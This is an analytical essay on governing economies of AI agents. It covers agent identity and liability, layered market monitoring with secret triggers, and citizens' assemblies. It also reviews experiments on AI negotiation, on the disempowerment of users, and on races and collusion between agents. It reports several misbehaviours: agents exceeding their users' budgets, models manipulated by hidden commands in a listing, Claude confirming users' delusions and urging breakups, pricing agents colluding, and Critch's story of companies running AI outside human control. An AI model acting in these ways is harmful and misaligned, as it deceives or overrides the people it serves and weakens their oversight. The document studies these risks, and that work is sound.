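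The most serious limit is that the town in the example owned the computers. In reality, companies own most computers of this kind, and equal budgets help no one until somebody puts computing time into the shared pool. If people could sell their credits freely, Ana could buy Chloe's, and much of the original inequality would return. But a ban on sales would stop Chloe from raising money she might need more than computing. Equal budgets therefore look most useful for rationing things that a community already controls. Some of the trials that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, such as sharing out water in a farming district, would fit that use.

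### Intelligence spread across many agents

Agent markets also raise a safety problem that tests of single models could miss. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, argues that AI able to do any task people routinely do may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which can do everything alone. For example, an agent writing a financial report might send one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends. Together, many such teams might be able to do nearly every kind of mental work, although nobody had designed or tested the whole. People might even do narrow jobs in these teams, for agents that set the aims.

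Ball cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as an early warning. The agents involved went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that verifying each agent does not ensure that the whole system is safe. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

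Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and outside law and insurance. Under the market's rules, an agent would post a bond before taking a risky job and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when transactions surged. Human and automated monitors would look for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable, and would keep some of their triggers secret so agents couldn't stay just below the limit. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

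The four layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses a tenth of dangerous events, all four miss one in 10,000. But if a single weakness, such as a corrupt official who controls the agents' registry, disables all four one time in a hundred, the failure rate is about a hundred times higher.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that many agents may be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because overseers can monitor messages and payments more easily than they can interpret a model's inner workings. That is plausible for agents that deal with each other in a supervised market, but much less so for thousands of copies of a model that a company runs inside its own data centre, unless the rules apply there too.

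### Knowing whose agent it is

Most of these rules are hard to enforce unless overseers can find out whom an agent works for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. It suggests giving agents identifiers, like number plates, that link them to a person or company whose identity has been verified. A trusted intermediary could keep the name secret until, for example, a court needed it. An identifier could also link an agent to any helpers it created, so that a criminal couldn't hide a harmful task by splitting it among them. Other tools would let people report incidents and undo an agent's actions, such as a mistaken payment.

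*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a reason to want such links. It estimates that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity. Some businesses already need them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), leading banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customers' accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised.

An identifier shows who is behind an agent, but Chan and colleagues stress that it does not settle who is liable for the damage. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent hires a shipping agent, which hires a customs agent that enters false figures on a form. Investigators with good logs can trace the figures to the customs agent, but the fault might lie with its owner, the developer of its model, the shipping agent that supplied bad data, or a stranger who hid malicious instructions on a web page. Tomašev and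 colleagues, in both of their papers, look to company law, under which a court can hold a group responsible as a single party. The victim would then not have to work out which party was at fault. But a newly formed team of agents may not have the assets a company usually has, so victims would also need the team to carry a bond or insurance.

Buyers might want certificates that an agent is safe, but a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that licensed private auditors compete for business, which could lead to the same problem because developers who choose and pay their own auditor may choose a lenient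 one.

A state can run the registry instead. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that lets people verify their identity once and link each agent to it, while staying anonymous to the businesses their agents deal with. Whether this also protects them from the state depends on who can look up the link, and on what grounds.

### Programmes for keeping people in charge

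The principles Ball set out for his team at OpenAI in August 2026, which he presented as his own views, would limit when AI agents must be identifiable. If an agent took a high-stakes action that affected bystanders' safety or property, such as driving a lorry, others would have to be able to trace that action to a responsible person or organisation. In many other settings, such as a dissident writing a pamphlet, people could use AI anonymously. This is a better rule than the one in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which would require a verified owner for every agent in the market. Ball's rule would still leave hard cases, such as an anonymous article that starts a run on a bank.

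Ball rejects the most radical decentralisation. He thinks a society has the balance of power wrong if any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others, or if one company or a small group of them controls the basic structure of the economy. He accepts collective action on a small class of serious risks, but wants to keep it "as narrow and modest as possible". His principles do not specify who would decide which risks qualify, a decision in which OpenAI would have an obvious interest.

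Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people to make some of these decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the race among AI developers to a stag hunt, and reject the view that each developer does best by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. A hunter who doubts the others therefore settles for a hare, even though everyone would prefer the stag.

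Whether the comparison holds depends on how much developers fear an accident. In the earlier example of two companies that could test their systems or skip the tests, an accident cost each company 200 points, and skipping paid better whatever the other company did. If an accident costs each of them 600 points and everything else stays the same, one company's expected scores change:

| | The other company tests | The other company skips |
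|---|---|---|
| This company tests | 37 | −60 |
| This company skips | 30 | −15 |

Each company now does better to test if the other tests, and to skip if the other skips. They no longer need anyone to force them to test, but they need to trust each other a lot, because testing is the better choice only for a company that is more than about 87 per cent sure the other will test too.

Landemore and Tang think inspection and a witness all sides believe could create that trust. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

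Taiwan has tried this kind of deliberation on a national scale. Tang recalls that in 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes, then chose a representative group of 447 people. They met online in 44 small groups. According to Tang, AI produced transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds, and only ideas that everyone in a group could accept went forward. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, but a global assembly would have no legislature to turn its proposals into law.

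Citizens' panels have usually had only tens or hundreds of members (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay, Landemore proposed using AI models to survey hundreds of millions of people about what AI should do and never do, and to draft a statement within months. People would then deliberate online, and national assemblies would later feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. The early stages would rely on products made by the companies that the public is supposed to restrain. Landemore admits that the models are biased, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that found many of them held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries.

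The final text would have the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore expects governments that defied it to lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint research or chips. That threat might work on a small country but would be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips.

An assembly would also be too slow to handle an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits for officials in advance and review their conduct afterwards. That is more realistic than having it set the pace of research month by month.

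### Whether common rules create a new centre

Most of these schemes need an office that agents and their developers can't ignore, whether it keeps a registry, halts trading or limits the pace of development. Critics can object that this brings back the central control that dispersal was supposed to avoid. If people earn, shop and bank through agents, an office that can cancel an agent's identity can stop its user from doing all three. Tomašev and colleagues concede in *Distributional AGI Safety* that enforcement requires some central infrastructure, and that whoever took control of it, human or AI, could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

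Supporters can reply that an authority with narrow rule-making powers differs greatly from one that directs the work. A highway authority can set speed limits and take away a licence, but it doesn't tell anyone where to drive. Under central automation, the people in charge decide what the machines make and who receives it, so they can reward or punish almost anyone. An authority that can only forbid a short list of dangers has far less to offer or withhold.

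This reply is sound, but a body set up for a narrow purpose may end up being used for others. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries messages between banks, had to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022 under European sanctions. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, refused Ukraine's request in 2022 to revoke Russia's domains because it saw its job as keeping the internet working. Many people supported the sanctions SWIFT carried out, but a registry of agents would give governments a similar power to cut off individuals.

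Designers can make the switch harder to misuse. One body could keep the registry while a court decides whom to remove from it. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that owners control without any central authority, whereas *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a central directory. Identifiers that owners control are harder for a government to cancel, even when they belong to a fraudster's agents.

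Shared rules can still be risky without a central authority. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. This happened because the protocol that directs internet traffic lets any network claim a route without proof. Networks have been slow to adopt a safer version, since each gains little until many others switch.

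The proposals differ in how much a captured centre could do:

| Proposal | What people would still decide | What the centre could do if someone captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and liability rules (Chan and colleagues) | What their agents do | Expose users, or shut their agents out |
| Ball's principles | Almost everything, often anonymously | Widen the list of dangers that justify control |
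| Equal-budget auctions | What their agents bid for | Change the budgets, or favour some users |
| Four layers of defence (Tomašev and colleagues) | What their agents do, within registered roles | Halt most agents' activity at once |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | How they use existing AI | Slow or speed up development for everyone, if governments enforced its decisions |

Identity rules with protected names come closest to dispersing control, and people could adopt them without agreeing on much else. Ball's principles also favour dispersal but leave open who would apply them. Equal-budget auctions let users keep steering their AIs, but give whoever issues the currency powers like those of a central bank and a welfare office combined. The assembly, as Landemore describes it, would be a weak central authority, but would become a strong one if governments gave its decisions legal force.

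The four layers of defence come closest to central control. Their overseers could limit what agents can do and pause all non-essential activity, which may be necessary in a dangerous patchwork. They would not choose people's goals or run the economy, so the plan falls short of central automation. But if nobody outside could overrule them, they would have much of the power of a singleton. If each pause ended automatically unless a court or legislature renewed it, overseers could act within seconds without staying in charge permanently.

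## Does a personal AI give its owner real power?

Common rules can limit the harm an agent does to other people, but they don't make it useful to its own user. A personal agent gives its user power if it can get good results when dealing with other people and their agents, and if the user keeps deciding what it should aim for. Experiments since 2025 give some reason to doubt both. The experiments don't address economic leverage, which people could lose no matter how good their agents were.

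### What a stronger agent gains

The most realistic experiment so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100 and an agent that would trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed everyone for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. After that, nobody could intervene. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals, and their users later met to hand over the goods. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

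Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, although only one set of deals counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, and nobody knew who had which. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. In one case, a person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

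The people who did worse hardly seemed to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they compared the results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But they at least saw several results, whereas someone who sells a bike for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

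People's instructions about how to bargain made little difference. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive didn't pay less, and sellers who did so got more mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed. In this market, though, the model Anthropic assigned to a person mattered more than the tactics the person chose. Steering an agent may determine what it pursues but have little effect on how well it does.

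Colleagues trading ping-pong balls have little reason to bargain hard. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger deals, with nine models bargaining over real cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers had two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with each other, then replaced one copy with a weaker model. Compared with DeepSeek-R1, weaker sellers accepted prices about 9.5 per cent lower on average, and weaker buyers paid up to about 2 per cent more.

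Those percentages are shares of the price, and a weak agent reduces a seller's profit by a larger percentage. A dealer who buys a car for $8,000 and normally sells it for $10,000 makes $2,000. If the price falls by 9.5 per cent, the profit falls by nearly half, to $1,050. However, the figures may not apply to everyday shopping. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive property largely determined the result.

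The seller's model also mattered much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points. Households mostly buy from companies, so if this pattern holds, a better personal agent would save a family less than a better sales agent would earn the shop. The family would benefit more from a better agent when selling something, such as a used car.

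Some agents disobeyed their users. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed to pay more than its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time. Agents also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, and some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller their budget. Zuckerberg promises an agent that understands everything its user cares about, including their finances, but these results suggest that such an agent might get a worse price than one that doesn't know how much its user can spend.

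### Finding a deal in a crowded market

An agent has to find a good offer before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and got no benefit unless the restaurant offered both. When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. In one market, going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

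Every model also tended to accept the first offer. First offers won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying quickly than by cooking better food or charging less. Paying for a stronger agent would not have solved this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at resisting fake reviews and hidden instructions, but in some tests it took the first offer every time. Some weaker models were also easy to manipulate, and sent all their payments to a business that had hidden commands in its description.

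The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. A marketplace could also solve the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and then delivering them together. But the user's agent can't make that change, because whoever runs the marketplace decides how the search works and when offers arrive. Those choices strongly affected the results in this experiment. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than to disloyalty, so even a loyal agent can fail its user badly.

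### What happens when everyone upgrades

If weak agents lose out to strong ones, giving everybody a better agent may help, depending on what they use it for. Suppose a woman will sell her boat for anything above $900 and a man will pay up to $1,000 for it. Any price in between suits them both, so their agents are bargaining over how to divide a surplus of $100. Assume for simplicity that the agents divide it in proportion to their strength. The seller's agent is three times as strong as the buyer's, and either person can triple their agent's strength for $10.

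| Who upgrades | Buyer's gain, after any upgrade | Seller's gain, after any upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25 | $75 |
| Only the buyer | $40 | $50 |
| Only the seller | $10 | $80 |
| Both | $15 | $65 |

The buyer and seller each do better by upgrading their agents, whatever the other does. If both upgrade, the boat still sells for $975, and the companies that supply the agents earn $20. Even if the upgrades were free, the seller would gain three times as much from the sale as the buyer. The buyer's position improves only if his agent catches up with hers.

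The example understates how much personal agents can help their owners because it holds the surplus fixed. Stronger agents completed more deals in Anthropic's market. If upgrading also led the pair to a second trade worth $100, the buyer would gain another $25, although the seller would gain another $75. Many uses also involve no opponent, such as helping a woman understand her diagnosis, where she loses nothing if her neighbour gets the same help.

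It also assumes that a stronger agent always wins a larger share, but that depends on the kind of dealing. An agent buying a phone has little left to gain once it knows the going rate, much as a careful child can draw with a supercomputer at noughts and crosses. A patent lawsuit is more like chess, where a better program keeps beating a good one, because there are always more documents to read and more arguments to try. Free agents could therefore make people nearly equal to those with stronger agents in simple dealings, but leave them far behind in complicated ones, which tend to involve more money.

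Politics can work like the boat sale. If every citizen's agent wrote to the health minister once a week, the ministry would use its own agents to summarise the letters, and each letter would have less influence than it does today.

### Unequal access, quality and numbers

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) describes three ways in which people's agents can be unequal: whether someone has an agent they can use, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. The number of agents is the clearest difference from earlier technology. A better phone helps one person do one thing at a time, but an insurer could set ten thousand agents to look for mistakes in its customers' claims. Copies of the same agent soon start to repeat each other's work, so adding more doesn't help indefinitely. Groups of varied agents that coordinate well can do much better, but organising them takes skill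 and money.

These gaps can be more harmful when some people rely on their agents more than others do. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend most on their agents and to suffer most when the service fails. If an agent misreads a tax form, a rich user's accountant may catch the mistake, but someone who uses an agent because she can't afford an accountant has nobody else to check it.

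That woman has no accountant today either, so a mediocre agent could still be a big improvement for her. An agent that fills in forms and looks for unclaimed benefits would do most for people who now miss out on them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether unequal agents would be more troubling than the inequalities people already live with. It argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. For example, an agent could compare sellers across several sites and ignore the order in which any one site lists them, but it would first have to stop routinely accepting the first offer.

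One proposed remedy is to certify agents' abilities so that people can insist on dealing with an agent no stronger than their own. This might work in a market with many sellers, but a tenant can't insist on it if only one landlord has a vacant flat. Sharp and colleagues prefer to explore "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a useful agent, even if some people had better ones. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice concerns the distribution of things everyone needs, whatever their aims in life.

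Criminal defence shows how hard it is to guarantee quality. Since 1963, the US Supreme Court has required states to provide a lawyer for people who face serious criminal charges and can't afford one, but many public defenders have far too many cases to give each client much time. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in. A public agent would also need enough independence to help its user appeal against a decision by the government that pays for it.

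### Meta's auction for extra computing

Meta plans to give billions of people free versions of its AI and to sell additional computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg says the auction will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct computing to whatever people collectively find most valuable. PPC Land points out that he does not explain in any detail how the auction would work.

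An auction would suit work that can wait. Someone who wanted to turn 200 hours of family video into a film could let the agent do it overnight, when low demand made computing cheap. But unlike the equal-budget auctions that some researchers propose, Meta's would let richer customers outbid poorer ones who needed the computing more.

Auctions also count a gain won from another person the same as a gain from making something new. Suppose a landlord raises the rent on 500 flats by $50 a month, and one tenant challenges the increase at a tribunal whose ruling will apply to every flat. The tenant has $600 a year at stake and the landlord has $300,000. Both want extra computing to prepare their arguments, and the landlord would get it because he would pay up to 500 times as much, although any money he gained would come from his tenants. A laboratory searching for a new antibiotic might lose the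 same auction, even though its success would benefit people who had never heard of it.

The tenants could respond by bidding together. As a group, they have as much at stake as the landlord, and their agents could find one another and collect the money at very little cost. Some tenants would be tempted to let others pay, as in Krier's bargaining. Still, if Meta let users pool their bids, personal agents might give people real power against a richer opponent by helping them act collectively.

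### When users stop steering

Even an excellent agent doesn't empower users who no longer form their own view of what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers had Claude models classify the conversations so that they did not have to read private chats themselves.

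The study treats people as disempowered when they believe false things about their situation, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A single chat rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether it could have any of these effects. They called the three risks reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. In an example of the first, Claude told users who believed intelligence agencies were stalking them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In the second, it called users' partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave them. In the third, it wrote whole series of romantic messages for users to send, with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying.

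Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. But if the 1-in-1,300 cases occurred at random, someone who had three chats a day would be more likely than not to have at least one within a year. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, because the researchers found much more of this potential in conversations with users who were in crisis or strongly attached to Claude. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

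Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret, as when some sent messages it had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. They apparently couldn't tell that the belief was false, much as Project Deal's participants couldn't easily tell that they had a worse negotiator. Zuckerberg argues that people's scrutiny will force developers to build trustworthy agents, but that depends on people noticing such problems.

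The study can't show how much harm Claude caused, because the researchers had no comparison group of similar people without AI. A friend might also have told these users to leave their partners. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed regret that came later. Claude's classifications were imperfect but usually close to human ones. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the people giving feedback had changed.

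Handing over a task, or losing the skill to do it, is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. Losing a skill matters more if people need it to notice the AI's mistakes. A shopkeeper whose AI agent keeps her accounts can safely forget how to do them by hand if she would still notice $40,000 going missing. If she wouldn't, she can't usefully supervise the agent, even though she could dismiss it at any time.

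### How well AI models support their users' judgement

Developers can influence how easily people slip into this kind of reliance. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support a person's ability to shape their own future. One AI model wrote 500 imaginary user requests for each behaviour, and another marked the responses.

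| Behaviour | What the tested model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accept a user's unusual values instead of pushing conventional ones | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Help a student without giving away the answer | 34% |
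| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |

No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, but they were the worst at accepting unusual values. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were the least likely to leave such decisions to the user. Newer models were not always better. Several of the latest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than their predecessors, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94 per cent on keeping social boundaries and its later Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 13 per cent.

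These scores depend on a debatable idea of what supporting agency means. An adult who asks for a straight recommendation about a job offer may feel patronised if the model refuses. The 468 people who marked a sample of the responses often disagreed with each other. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that definitions of agency differ and discourage treating the scores as a target.

The results do show a problem with an agent that simply adopts its user's goals, as Zuckerberg wants. Models score higher on some of the tests for following instructions and on others for resisting them. A user who writes "just tell me whether to quit" is steering the model, but is also asking it to make the decision.

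### Gains in ability, and ways to protect judgement

Personal AI also lets people do things they couldn't do before. Zuckerberg writes that his eight-year-old daughter can program her ideas and make videos in an evening, when the same work would once have taken him months or been impossible. He runs an AI company, so he has an interest in telling such stories, and his daughter's situation is unusual. But plenty of people with no training can now build a working website or understand a legal letter in a foreign language. These gains are real even if someone else has a stronger model, and people can get them while still thinking for themselves, as Zuckerberg's daughter does when she decides what her video is about.

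Workplace research partly supports this. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped less experienced staff most, allowing them to partly catch up with their coworkers. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this would continue if agents did whole jobs with little human involvement. An assistant that helps a new employee write a better report gives her a chance to learn, but if an agent writes the report alone, she may only save time.

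Some protections don't depend on the model behaving well. A bank can enforce a spending limit that holds even if a seller persuades the agent to exceed it, which would prevent the budget breaches that Zhu and colleagues observed. Users could also tell their agents to collect three offers and ask before accepting one. In Project Deal, a single question to the user would have prevented the purchase of a second snowboard. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so it makes sense for agents to ask only about decisions that are expensive, personal or hard to reverse.

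OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to act. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it wanted AI that more people could "access, understand, and help shape". On 29 October, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made human agency one of the Model Spec's five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Within boundaries OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and treat people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

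The word "ordinarily" allows a model to hesitate when a man asks it to write his fiftieth message to a woman he has just met. It also allows the model to decide that his request doesn't reflect what he really values, which is a smaller version of the power Yudkowsky wanted to give a superintelligence. The model would respect the man's agency more if it raised its doubts once and then did what he decided, at least where nobody else would be harmed.

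Stating a value does not ensure that a model acts on it. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings, and in Sharma and colleagues' study, conversations that put users' judgement at risk received higher ratings. The researchers also tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering responses were. They suggest training on people's longer-term outcomes instead. A developer could ask willing users a month later whether they still agreed with the advice they had taken, or whether they would send the same message again. Fewer people would answer than press a thumbs-up button, but they would have seen how things turned out.

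## Does competition between many AIs lead to races and coordination failure?

Users who stop supervising their agents often do it for convenience. Companies may stop supervising theirs to keep up with faster rivals. If they all do, people could lose oversight of much of the economy without anyone wanting that.

### Two insurers drop human review

Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims and together take in $100 million a year from customers. Having a person check each decision slows an insurer down and costs it 10 per cent of its revenue. Without the checks, mistakes cost it 30 per cent. If only one insurer drops the checks, its faster service attracts 60 per cent of the other's customers. The table shows one insurer's yearly income after these costs, in millions of dollars.

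| | The rival keeps human checks | The rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| This insurer keeps human checks | 45 | 18 |
| This insurer drops them | 56 | 35 |

Each insurer earns more by dropping the human checks, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn $35 million instead of the $45 million they would have earned if both had kept them. Neither gains customers, because both are now equally fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither insurer's AI has disobeyed, and both insurers could have calculated these payoffs in advance. Both would welcome a law requiring the checks.

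The result depends on how easily customers switch. If the faster insurer attracted only 20 per cent of its rival's customers, dropping the checks while the rival kept them would reduce its earnings from $45 million to $42 million. If the rival dropped them, an insurer would earn $36 million by keeping its checks and $35 million by dropping them too. Both insurers would therefore keep the checks. Competition threatens human review most in businesses where speed attracts many customers, such as share trading.

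### A web of companies that nobody controls

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, imagined a whole economy under this kind of pressure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software that begins as a management assistant takes over managers' jobs, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. These companies give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell goods very cheaply.

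Regulators can't follow what these companies are doing, and courts find no harm because consumers are getting such good prices. By the time people realise that the web isn't serving their interests, they depend on it too much to stop it. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, automation starts with engineers' jobs instead of managers'. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. All the versions end the same way because competition pushes them in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would change little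 if another company took its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align each AI.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, replied that the AIs in the story seemed to be misaligned in the ordinary way. He asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AIs were aligned with its shareholders. People who trade with each other also produce a great deal, most of which ends up as things people want. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where events were heading, and aligned machines would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. Christiano agreed that companies reinvesting everything would grow faster than those that also support people, but he thought the difference would be tiny. If competition threatened to lead to war, aligned AIs could help their owners negotiate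 a treaty.

Critch answered that a board might tell its AI chief executive to consult it less often so that the company could keep up. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board might tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they would have failed to strike that bargain. Critch also objected to treating alignment as either complete or absent. If each of 10,000 decisions in a row preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, only about 37 per cent would remain at the end. (This assumes that the errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.)

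In the insurers' game, loyal AIs would warn both insurers that they would be worse off if they both dropped the checks, as Christiano expects. But unless the insurers could make a binding agreement, a loyal AI would still advise each of them to drop the checks, which supports Critch. Christiano's objection is much stronger against the end of Critch's story. Companies might accept worse decisions to keep their customers, but it is hard to see why owners with obedient AIs would let the oxygen run out. Critch's story is therefore more convincing as an account of how people lose control than of how they die out.

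### How AI agents behave in groups

The dispute turns partly on whether AI agents can find good bargains with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide what can go wrong into three classes:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two delivery robots each wait for the other to go first |
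| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two insurers drop human checks |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when others need them to compete | Two shops' agents keep prices high |

The examples in the table are invented. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, promises that nobody can trust, feedback loops, and competition that selects for ruthless agents. They stress that aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want different things. Separating the classes is useful because a remedy for one failure can cause another. If the insurers' agents can talk in private, they can agree to keep the human checks, but also to double the premiums.

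In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could share a resource without using it up. Five agents fished in a simulated lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit, so the agents could take 10 tonnes each indefinitely. If they took 12 each, the lake would hold 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, too little for another catch of 60. Most models emptied this lake or used up similar resources, and even the best model sustained them in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

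A 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gives reason to doubt that more capable models cooperate better. Agents could keep their money or pay into a shared pot that made everyone richer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering, often contributed little, while some simpler models contributed reliably. Reasoning can help an agent see that everyone would gain from cooperation, but also that it would gain even more by letting the others pay. Neither experiment included a government that could set quotas, which many countries use to protect fish stocks.

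Agents that set prices often cooperate when they should compete. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found the same with agents based on GPT-4, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

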